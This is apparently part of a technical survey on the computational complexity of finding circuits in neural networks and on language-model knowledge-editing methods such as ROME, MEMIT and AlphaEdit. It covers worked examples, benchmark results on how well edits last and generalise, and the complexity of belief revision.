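Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, the quasi-minimal sufficient circuit. It gives the right output and includes one neuron, the breaking point, whose removal is known to change that output. To find such a circuit, we consider deleting all the network's neurons one by one in some fixed order. The output is right before the first deletion and wrong after the last, so at least one deletion along the way must turn it from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a deletion by testing the network halfway through the sequence, keeping the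 half that starts with a right output and ends with a wrong one, and repeating. A network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests. A similar search finds quasi-minimal patches.

In exchange, we lose control over the size of the circuit. In the ten-neuron network, deleting the edge CD first and then the vertex D leads to the circuit of eight neurons, because any further deletion breaks it. If we delete the input neuron first, the output changes at once, and the "circuit" is the whole network. We also know only that one neuron in the circuit matters, and any number of the others may be superfluous. A good deletion order helps, and users can choose one with heuristics such as looking at gradients.

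Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of circuit-finding. A widely used algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023) goes through a network's components and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in every network, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Users then get circuits that reproduce the tested behaviour but include parts that don't contribute to it.

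*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes circuits that break when we remove any single component from circuits that break when we remove any set of components. Its example uses XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit combines three components by XOR, where two output x₁ and the third outputs x₂. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves x₂ again. An algorithm that only tries single removals would therefore stop too early.

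This can't happen if the test of a circuit is monotone, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components, removing each one the circuit can do without, then leaves a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without making it fail. This takes n tests for n components, compared with about log n for a quasi-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues had left open how hard it is to find such a circuit when its size doesn't matter, so the result settles a special case of that question. The test isn't monotone for networks in general, since a neuron with negative weights can cancel the effect of others. Hadad and colleagues make it monotone by requiring the circuit to keep working while the components outside it take any values they could take over a whole range of inputs. Even with this stricter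 test, they need an assumption about which values can occur together.

### Trying SAT solvers

The local versions of sufficiency, ablation, clamping and patching are in NP because we can check a proposed set of neurons by running the network. Every problem in NP has a fast translation into SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula, which includes the previous section's 3-SAT as a special case. SAT solvers take exponential time in the worst case but often work well on formulas that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues therefore suggest translating circuit questions into SAT and using these solvers, which researchers understand better than circuit-finding heuristics. Global sufficiency is Σp2-complete, so under standard assumptions it has no polynomial-size translation into SAT.

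Hadad and colleagues use a solver of this family slightly differently. They call a set of components a blocking set if every circuit that passes the test contains at least one of them. When the test is monotone, any circuit that contains at least one member of every blocking set also passes, so the smallest such circuit is the smallest one that passes the test.

In the ten-neuron network with the triangle, for example, the input neuron, the output neuron and the vertex neurons A, B and C are each a blocking set, so all five must be in the circuit. Any two edge neurons also form a blocking set, because only two edges remain without them. To hit all of these pairs, the circuit needs at least three of the four edge neurons. D also forms a blocking set with each edge of the triangle. We can hit those three sets by including D or by choosing the triangle's three edges, and the second option adds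 no neurons because the circuit needs three edge neurons anyway. This gives the same circuit as before, with 5 + 3 = 8 neurons.

Finding the smallest collection that contains at least one member of every set on a list is NP-complete too. Hadad and colleagues use a solver for MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT. They tried this on small image-recognition networks, listing only blocking sets with up to three components. When the list is incomplete, the solver's answer may be too small to work as a circuit, but no working circuit can be smaller. In some runs, removing components one at a time produced a circuit the same size as the solver's answer, which proves that this circuit was the smallest possible.

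Hadad and colleagues found that proving a circuit stays close to the network's output took far longer than testing it on samples, but gave more reliable circuits. On a network for handwritten digits, they removed neurons one by one and tested each circuit on sampled images. This took 0.3 seconds and gave circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them stayed close to the network's output on all images in a small neighbourhood of the samples. They then used a verification program to prove agreement on the whole neighbourhood before each removal, which took about ten minutes and gave circuits of 15.8 neurons, all of which stayed close. On small colour photographs, verification raised the time from 0.2 seconds to about 50 minutes, and the share of circuits that stayed close from 46.5% to 100%. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art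 models.

The low figures for sampling illustrate interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs tested but fails on others. Adolfi and colleagues attribute these illusions partly to the gap in complexity between local sufficiency (NP) and global sufficiency (Σp2).

### What the proofs leave out

Adolfi and colleagues treat single neurons of an MLP as the units of a circuit. Transformers contain MLPs, so a method that finds the smallest set of neurons in any transformer would also have to solve the hard MLP cases. But researchers can also search among larger components, such as attention heads or convolutional filters, which are far fewer in number.

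The hard networks are hand-built, like the one for 3-SAT in the previous section. Trained networks might be easier, for example because they contain many circuits for the same behaviour and a search is likely to find one. (Counting the sufficient circuits to check this is itself intractable in general.) Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against trained networks being easier, since existing heuristics often return circuits that contradict each other or don't reproduce the behaviour. That seems like fairly weak evidence, because a poor heuristic can fail on an easy problem too.

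For editing, it matters more that all these problems are about choosing neurons, whereas an editor has to choose weight values. A capability can therefore be easy to edit even when it is hard to locate. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit in the ten-neuron network means finding a triangle, and in larger networks of the same design it means finding a large clique. But we can change the network's answer from "yes" to "no" without knowing where the clique is, by lowering the bias of the output neuron from −2 to −4.

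### Does knowing the location help an editor?

Researchers often test whether they have found where a network stores a fact by changing the neurons or layers that seem to hold it and checking that the model's answers change accordingly. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) cite 14 studies that do this. They argue that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change or was the best one to edit, or that edits work better where the localisation is stronger. They compared the layers that a localisation method picks out in language models with the layers where editing works, and reported surprising differences.

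The SqueezeNet repair described in the previous section supports the same conclusion, though it was done for a different purpose. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the repair at ten layers and it succeeded at seven, so success at any one layer is poor evidence that the network's errors were located there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ask the converse question, whether a successful edit tells us anything about where a behaviour is located. Adolfi and colleagues cite both papers as reasons to doubt the link between localisation and editing. More rigorous localisation might restore the link, but Hadad and colleagues' 2026 experiments don't settle this, since they measure the size and faithfulness of circuits and not how well edits to them work.

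An editor who only has to pick a layer doesn't need localisation, because trying every layer of a 48-layer language model is tedious but feasible. The search becomes hard when the editor has to pick a subset of neurons, because a single block of 1,000 neurons has more than 10^300 subsets.

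## How do editing methods for language models avoid the hard problem?

The most widely used editing methods for language models pick a layer in advance and then rewrite one weight matrix in it, mostly by solving linear equations. Researchers call this approach "locate-then-edit", and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) still describes it as dominant. The facts it edits have a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle is in the city of Seattle". An edit changes the object, for example from Seattle to Paris.

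### A weight matrix as a memory

A transformer's feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W. Meng, Bau and colleagues treat W as a memory in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The list of numbers k that goes into W is a key, and the list v = Wk that comes out is the value stored under that key. They argue that when the model processes the end of a subject's name, the key identifies the subject and the value contains facts about it. Attention in later layers then carries those facts to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

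The editing method ROME finds a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new fact, then changes the weight matrix W so that it maps k* to v*.

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name until the model loses the fact, then restores one internal state at a time to its noise-free value and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the subject's last token (a word or word fragment) recovered 8.7 points. ROME then makes every edit to a given model at the same layer, which is layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements but skips the tracing and uses a software toolkit's default layer.

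The key k* is the average of the model's keys at the last token of short random texts that end with the subject's name.

To find v*, ROME keeps the weights fixed and replaces the block's output at that token with a list of numbers z. It adjusts z by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error falls as the model gives "Paris" a higher probability after "The Space Needle is in the city of". A second term in the error penalises changes in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the final z becomes v*.

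Only then does ROME change W. Suppose the columns of a matrix K are the keys of everything W already stores. We want the change Δ that disturbs the values of those keys least in total:

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to (W + Δ)k* = v*,

where ‖ΔK‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔK. With C = KKᵀ, the new matrix is

W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The update is "rank-one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The column, v* − Wk*, is the correction to the output for k*. The row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, determines how much of this correction the update also adds, as a side effect, to the output for every other key.

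Nobody has a list of all the keys that W stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update, so an average over the sample works as well as a sum. They estimate C once and reuse it for every edit.

### A worked example

Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself. We want the edited matrix to map the key k* = (1, 0) to the value v* = (0, 1).

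The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Since C is the identity, C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The update therefore has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as required.

The key (0, 1) still maps to (0, 1) because it has no overlap with k*. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to map to itself, now maps to (0, 1.4), because its overlap with k* is 0.6 and so it receives 0.6 of the correction.

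In a language model, related subjects tend to have similar keys. Meng and colleagues therefore expect an update of this kind to disturb related subjects more easily than randomly chosen ones, so they check whether an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also affects the model's output about places like the Louvre.

The calculation does not require a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different design.

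### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In a follow-up, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, present MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. The columns of K₁ are now the keys of the new facts, and those of M₁ are the values they should have. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the old and new pairs combined, and the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁.

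R contains the corrections for all the new facts. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a constant λ that is typically 15,000. This weights the old memories as if there were 15,000 typical keys to preserve. A larger λ protects old behaviour better but makes the edits less effective.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires W to send k* exactly to v*, while MEMIT allows some error if correcting it would change the outputs for the old keys too much. In the 2×2 example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target.

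MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes tend to be more robust. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first uses gradient descent to find what the model's internal state should be after layer 8. It then updates layer 3 to make a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to make a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. A change to one layer alters the keys in the next, so MEMIT recomputes the keys after each update.

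Like ROME, MEMIT stores a fact under its subject, so edits work in only one direction. Someone who edits "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" has to edit "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

### Keeping preserved keys out of the update

C and C₀ penalize damage to old keys but don't prevent it. (The original ROME and MEMIT formulas include these terms. Suresh and Hariharan print the formulas without them, and write that the methods have no mechanism or term to protect other knowledge.) In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that these methods give too much weight to the new facts, and that the damage builds up over successive batches of edits. Their method restricts the update to directions that have no effect on the keys to be preserved.

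Let the columns of K₀ be the preserved keys. AlphaEdit computes orthonormal eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are perpendicular to every preserved key. If these are the columns of U, then P = UUᵀ projects onto their span, and PK₀ = 0. Any update of the form ΔP therefore does not change the preserved values, since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

Within this restriction, AlphaEdit minimises

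‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where V₁ contains the target values and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The three terms penalise errors on the new facts, large updates, and damage to earlier edits. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁ and I is the identity matrix.

We can use this idea to protect (0.6, 0.8) in the 2×2 example. The only direction perpendicular to it is (0.8, −0.6). If we leave out the penalty on large updates, the new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) to itself, as we want. But it also sends the key (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), whereas the ROME update didn't change that key's output. Protecting both keys would leave no direction for the edit, because together they span the plane.

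A similar problem arises in real models. Fang and colleagues take K₀ from 100,000 facts, far more than a key has entries, so there may be no direction perpendicular to all the keys. They note that eigenvalues (the stretching factors) are rarely exactly zero and treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. Preserved values can therefore change slightly, because the proof that they stay the same applies only to the version that uses eigenvalues of exactly zero.

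Suresh and Hariharan add that the guarantee depends on identifying the right keys and covers only a fixed sample of them. In their tests, AlphaEdit's protection was stable up to 3,000 edits but weakened after about 5,000.

AnyEdit, a 2025 method from much of the same group, extends editing from short facts to text of any length and format. Fang and colleagues describe it as recursive.

### Learned editors and external memories

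Another approach is to train other networks to do the editing. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, whose editor networks turn the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use into a more targeted weight change. For a matrix of 1,000 by 4,000 weights, that gradient has 4 million entries, but for a single token it is always one column multiplied by one row, so the editor networks can take in 5,000 numbers that describe it completely. MEND trains these networks on examples of edits, after which each new edit takes a single step. The training is itself a non-convex search, so MEND has no guarantee of a good edit either.

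*Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) trains an editor without giving it any gradients. The editor proposes changes to the weights of one layer and receives a reward based on how well the changed network performs. On a small digit classifier, it learned to cut accuracy on the digit 7 from 90% to 0% while accuracy on the other digits stayed at about 93%. Malik says optimising all the layers is infeasible for now because the number of possible changes makes training unstable.

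Other systems keep the original weights and store the edits elsewhere, much as REASSURE adds a patch network. SERAC keeps a list of edits and sends questions about them through a separate set of weights. GRACE stores corrections in a codebook and looks them up inside the network, and MELO switches on small additional blocks of weights for inputs that need them. The more recent WISE adds a second memory beside the original one. IKE puts the new facts in the prompt. All of these need a way to decide whether an edit applies to an input. If that decision is right, unrelated inputs go through the original model, so locality depends on the decision rather than on the size of a weight change.

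### What the edits cost

For GPT-J, the MEMIT paper gives the time that four methods need for 10,000 edits on workstations with NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards:

| Method | Time for 10,000 edits | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 98 seconds | Training the editor networks |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 29 minutes | Trial runs to choose settings |
| MEMIT | 7.4 hours | Sampling 100,000 keys |
| ROME, one edit after another | 12.3 hours | Sampling 100,000 keys |

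MEND's training takes hours to days, according to the ROME paper. A single ROME edit takes about 2 seconds on GPT-2 XL and 4 seconds on GPT-J. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT takes about 9 hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, and 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model that stores its weights with fewer bits. AlphaEdit takes hardly any more time than the methods it builds on, because it computes P once and reuses it for every edit.

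All of these methods take little compute compared with retraining. MEMIT is about 15 times slower than fine-tuning one layer, but it is preferable because it does less damage to the model. After 10,000 edits, the fine-tuned model could no longer write fluent text.

MEMIT takes 7.4 hours, with 6.5 spent searching for target values and 0.9 computing and applying the updates. Most of that 0.9 hours is spent inverting a large matrix. The searches are independent, so running them in parallel would save much of the time.

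### Why the update is easy and the target is not

Finding the smallest change to a single layer is NP-hard in general, but ROME solves a different problem, so it can compute its update with a few matrix operations.

ROME uses a layer, matrix and token position chosen in advance, so it doesn't have to search over subsets of neurons, and no unknown weights from different layers are multiplied together. The matrix also comes after the block's nonlinear function, so the block's output is linear in the matrix's weights, as in the output-layer repairs described earlier. The fixed choice does not suit every fact. Causal tracing shows that GPT-2 XL recalls who made Windows Media Player mostly at the word "Windows", but ROME would edit at the last token of the name. The layer matters too, since MEMIT worked considerably worse on GPT-J's late layers.

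The update only has to produce the intermediate target v*, not the network's final output. Requiring the model to output "Paris" involves every later layer, but once we have v*, the requirement becomes (W + Δ)k* = v*, a set of linear equations. Even if the update satisfies them exactly, the model may not give the new answer to a particular question, because k* is an average and the key for that question will differ from it slightly.

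Finally, ROME and MEMIT minimise the total change over a sample of keys, which does not guarantee a small change on every input. The output for a rare key that overlaps strongly with k* can change a great deal, because that key adds almost nothing to C. AlphaEdit's restriction is stricter, but it too covers only the sampled keys. All three methods therefore offer weaker guarantees than the provable repair methods. However, ROME minimises the change in the matrix's outputs on typical text, which is probably a better measure of harm than the size of the weight change.

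These simplifications make the update easy, but not the search for v*. That search is non-convex because the later layers, which lie between z and the model's answer, contain all the nonlinear functions that made exact repair hard. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck at a point where every small step makes the result worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

In the 3-SAT network from earlier, the weights are trivial to set once we know the right values for the first-layer neurons, but finding those values means solving the formula. Choosing v* is the same kind of problem, because we are looking for an input to the remaining layers that produces a desired output. In the worst case, therefore, locate-then-edit methods only move the difficulty into the choice of target. ROME runs at most 20 steps of gradient descent to find the target and MEMIT 25, and both use the result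 without proof that it is the best target or even a good one. This usually works on real language models. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J assigned the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases.

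## Do edits last, and do their consequences follow?

The 98.9% figure for GPT-J comes from a lenient test. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1% passes, even if its most likely answer is "London".

Most editing papers report success rates on the edited question, paraphrases of it and unrelated questions, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers score an answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The tester gives the model only the question used for the edit, word for word. At each step the model receives the correct answer so far instead of its own output, which is called teacher forcing. The tester stops the output at the length of the correct answer and scores the share of tokens that match.

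Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", and the edited model starts with "Pablo". The test program replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" before asking for the next word. If the model then continues with "Coppola", it scores 50%, even though a user would have seen an answer starting with "Pablo".

### Scoring the answers a user would see

Yang and colleagues compared this procedure with a more realistic one. They put task instructions before the question, let the model generate each word from its own previous output until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge whether the answer was right. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and they edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. They tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, starting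 from a fresh copy of the model for each edit.

Average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% with the usual scoring to 38.9% with realistic scoring. On paraphrased questions it fell from 77.9% to 35.1%. QAEdit's new questions explain little of the drop, because success also fell on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues varied each part of the procedure separately on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 of the questions. Their results are arranged below so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

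| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual procedure | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

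A few lines of instructions apparently make GRACE's codebook look-up fail. The other methods lose the most in the last row. Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text, repeating the answer or adding something irrelevant or false. One model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics but then kept repeating the name, so part of the drop reflects a failure to stop generating, not a missing fact. Other continuations contradict the answer, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

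QAEdit also differs from older benchmarks in that its edits correct errors. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that almost all evaluations turn true answers into false ones. Earlier work had found that planting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake, so those evaluations probably overstate how well the methods work.

### One edit after another

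A developer who keeps a model up to date has to edit it again and again. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections in sequence to the same model and then asked all the questions again, with realistic scoring. ROME, MEMIT and MEND got at most 0.2% of them right on any model. WISE got between 6% and 20%, and FT-M did best with 53% on Llama-2, 45% on Mistral and 23% on Llama-3. (The paper gives 9.3% as the average for all methods except FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3%.)

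The models also lost most of what they had known before, except with GRACE, which scored 100% on unrelated questions but had learned only about 2% of the corrections. The other methods averaged about 4% on the unrelated questions, and none scored above 21%.

A smaller experiment shows how this happens. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 corrections to Llama-3-8B and retested every earlier batch after each new one. Accuracy on the first batch started high but fell sharply as they added the others, and the later batches never reached the first batch's initial accuracy.

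Whether edits are made together or one after another seems to matter more than how many there are. In the same study, MEMIT worked best when it made all the edits in one batch, although no method got above 30% on 1,000 edits in the tests of different batch sizes. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing remains effective at 10,000 edits, while the best sequential methods fall far behind. This suggests that a developer who still has the original weights could keep a list of all edits and apply the whole list to those weights as one batch whenever a new edit arrives. With MEMIT this should take fairly little compute, because the slow search for target values depends only on the original model and need not be repeated for old edits.

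The number of edits a model can take varies with the editing method. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested methods on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama-2-7B within a few hundred edits. WISE avoided a collapse, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy on the new facts had fallen back to that of the unedited model. AlphaEdit held up for thousands of edits in the tests described earlier.

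Several methods from 2026 aim to raise these numbers:

- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines editors that cope with long sequences and finds that they share a normalisation step, which rescales quantities used in the update. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it compares edits from the second half of a sequence with and without the first half before them. With normalisation, the early edits can make the later ones work better, the reverse of what happened with MEMIT.
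- GLIME, from *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), rehearses old edits while it makes new ones. The paper scores freely generated answers and reports better generalisation than existing methods with as many as 5,000 accumulated edits.
- RLSEdit, from *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), addresses the problem that protecting every earlier edit exactly requires an ever-growing list of constraints. It replaces the constraints with penalties for moving away from the original weights and from chosen reference points.
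- RoSE, from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), scores 64.9% after 40 edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a test of whether the edited model follows instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it scores 67.3% after 20 edits but only 59.2% after 40.

These figures come from the papers that introduce the methods, and the tests are very different. A method that starts to fail after 40 edits in one test isn't necessarily worse than one that still works after 5,000 in another.

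### Retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning

Thede and colleagues also asked whether special editing methods are needed. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions about facts added to or changed in Wikidata between February and July 2024, divided into eight rounds. They compared MEMIT, WISE, ROME and a variant of ROME with two general techniques on five models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

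Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. It stores every question with its answer and, when somebody asks something, adds the two most similar entries to the prompt. This was nearly perfect on the stored questions, since the answer is then in the prompt. It also answered 79% of rephrased questions correctly, and 66% of questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. It beat every editing method on every measure, and with half a million entries stored, it took at most twice as long to answer. But it has a form of forgetting too, because rephrased questions about older facts more often retrieve the wrong entries as the store grows.

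The other technique was LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. It matched or beat the editing methods and did well for about the first 100,000 updates, but its accuracy then fell to the original model's level or below. Averaging the new matrices with the previous ones after each round, with a weight of 0.25, largely fixed this. The averaged version did worse than plain LoRA at first but overtook it after about 100,000 updates.

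LoRA and the weight editors take about the same time to answer a question, but Thede and colleagues didn't equalise the compute spent on making the updates, and Hase and colleagues know of no editing paper that does. The comparison also leaves out AlphaEdit and everything newer, though retrieval does well in later work too. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) present LightEdit, which retrieves relevant facts and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as it generates. They report that it beats existing lifelong editors on three benchmarks.

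### What should follow from an edit

An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris implies that it is also in France and that a visitor will need euros. Two benchmarks from 2023 made it standard to test for such consequences. RippleEdits tests facts that an edit implies, and MQuAKE uses questions that require the edited fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. Hase and colleagues cite both as evidence that edits generalise poorly to related facts.

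More recently, WikiBigEdit tested questions that require combining two facts, both of which are among the updates. One question combines "podcast is named after iPod" with "iPod is made by Apple" without mentioning the iPod. A model that had learned both facts would have the information needed to answer. On these questions, plain LoRA ended at or below the accuracy of the unedited model, and retrieval, which did very well elsewhere, barely exceeded it.

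Thede and colleagues traced the failure of retrieval to two causes. The system found both facts for only 10% of the questions, probably because the questions don't name the thing that connects the facts. Even when both facts were in the prompt, the models mostly failed to combine them. The five models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so larger current models may well combine facts better, but the system would still have to find both facts first.

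Hase and colleagues built a setting in which the right response to an edit is known exactly. They wrote a program that generates sentences about entities from Wikidata, with built-in dependencies between facts. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely to be an architect. They trained a transformer from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit to where a person studied, the Bayesian model gives the correct new probability for each occupation. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

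They doubt that the usual approach could have worked. Editing typically takes a few gradient steps that make one answer more likely, much like ordinary training on text. Because the training data are fixed, the model never had to learn how one new fact should change its other beliefs. A few more steps of the same kind are therefore unlikely to make it revise those beliefs.

### How hard is it to revise beliefs correctly?

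For decades, philosophers and logicians have studied belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should respond to information that contradicts its beliefs. Hase and colleagues argue that model editing inherits the difficulties of belief revision. Sometimes nobody knows what the right result would be. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, for example, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

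Logicians have proposed precise definitions, which make it possible to prove how hard revision is. Let K be a formula that describes the old knowledge and p a formula for the new information. A "world" is a way of making every basic fact true or false, and Mod(K) is the set of worlds in which K is true. Winslett's definition, as given in *Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux*, is

Mod(K ∘ p) = the union, over all m in Mod(K), of {m′ in Mod(p) : m △ m′ is minimal},

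where m △ m′ is the set of facts on which the two worlds differ. It is minimal if no other world in Mod(p) differs from m on only some of those facts. In other words, we start from each world we thought possible and make only the changes that p forces on us.

Suppose K states that Obama is American, Trudeau is Canadian and the Louvre is in Paris, and that American and Canadian are the only nationalities. The new information p is that Obama and Trudeau have the same nationality. There are two minimal changes, making Trudeau American and making Obama Canadian, and the definition keeps both resulting worlds. It still follows that the Louvre is in Paris, because moving it would be an unnecessary change, but no longer that Obama is American, because he is Canadian in one of the two worlds.

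Eiter and Gottlob (1992) proved in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* that deciding whether a statement q follows from K ∘ p, given K, p and q, is Πp2-complete. The reason is similar to the one for global circuits. To show that q does not follow, we must find a world that the update keeps and where q is false. Confirming that the update keeps this world means ruling out every smaller change, and with n basic facts there can be up to 2^n worlds to check.

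Other definitions don't avoid the problem. Nebel (1996), in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, notes that revision is always at least as hard as satisfiability, because satisfiability is a special case of it. Revision is somewhat easier if the knowledge is already sorted into a list of alternatives ranked from most to least plausible. It then means finding the first alternative compatible with the new information. Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues, in *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change*, show that this takes only a logarithmic number of calls to a SAT solver, and report that it is practical for large knowledge bases.

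One easy case looks a lot like editing. Horn formulas consist of rules such as "if a and b, then c", bans such as "not both a and b", and plain facts. Eiter and Gottlob showed that if K is Horn and p is a short Horn formula, the question can be answered in polynomial time under five standard definitions, including Winslett's. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in Paris" is a single plain fact, so it counts as a short Horn formula.

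Unfortunately, Winslett's definition then gives the wrong answer. The smallest change that puts the Space Needle in Paris leaves everything else as it was, so the tower is now in both Paris and Seattle, but not in France. The definition guarantees only that p is true, and it treats rules like "whatever is in Paris is in France" as old beliefs that the update can overturn. To get the consequences we want, we have to include the rules in p. *Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux* does this for databases, treating the stored facts as K and the rules as the update. But p is then as long as the list of rules, so the guarantee for short updates no longer applies.

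An easy first update may also make the next one hard, because its result may not be expressible as a Horn formula. In *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri start with "x and y" and add "not both x and y". The result is "exactly one of x and y", which no Horn formula can express. They propose storing two Horn approximations instead, one slightly too weak and one slightly too strong. Updating both with a single Horn rule takes linear time, but they give no guarantee that the approximations stay accurate or small after many updates.

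### Does this apply to a neural network?

A language model doesn't contain a list of formulas, so these theorems don't apply to it directly, but they do rule out a perfect editor. Suppose a network could store any knowledge base K, and an efficient editor could always update it with p so that the network then answered every q quickly and correctly. Running the editor and then the network would solve a Πp2-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

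However, no network meets that standard before an edit either. Deciding whether q follows from K alone is coNP-complete, and a single pass through a network takes polynomial time. Hase and colleagues add that language models are much less coherent than people, and that it isn't clear whether they have one set of beliefs or imitate the many people who wrote their training data. When an edit fails to carry over to a related fact, the cause may be the editing method, or the model may never have been consistent about such facts.

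The questions that edited models fail in practice are also much easier than the hard cases. Getting from podcasts to the iPod to Apple takes two look-ups, which a simple program with a list of the facts would do instantly. The poor results on such questions are evidence against the methods and models tested, and complexity theory gives no reason to think a better method would fail.

Editors could therefore reply that they only need to get right the consequences people will ask about. Hase and colleagues make a related point about agents, that a person who sees something puzzling doesn't stop everything to work out all its implications, and would be irrational to do so. Restricting the questions doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, because Eiter and Gottlob's result already applies to a single question q. But most ordinary questions are probably only a few easy steps from the edited fact,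 and a system can work out those steps when asked instead of storing every consequence in the weights in advance.

In WikiBigEdit, only about 3.9% of changed facts could be chained with another changed fact, which is slight evidence that the consequences of edits are manageable. But this figure excludes chains that run through unchanged facts, and such chains are presumably much more common.

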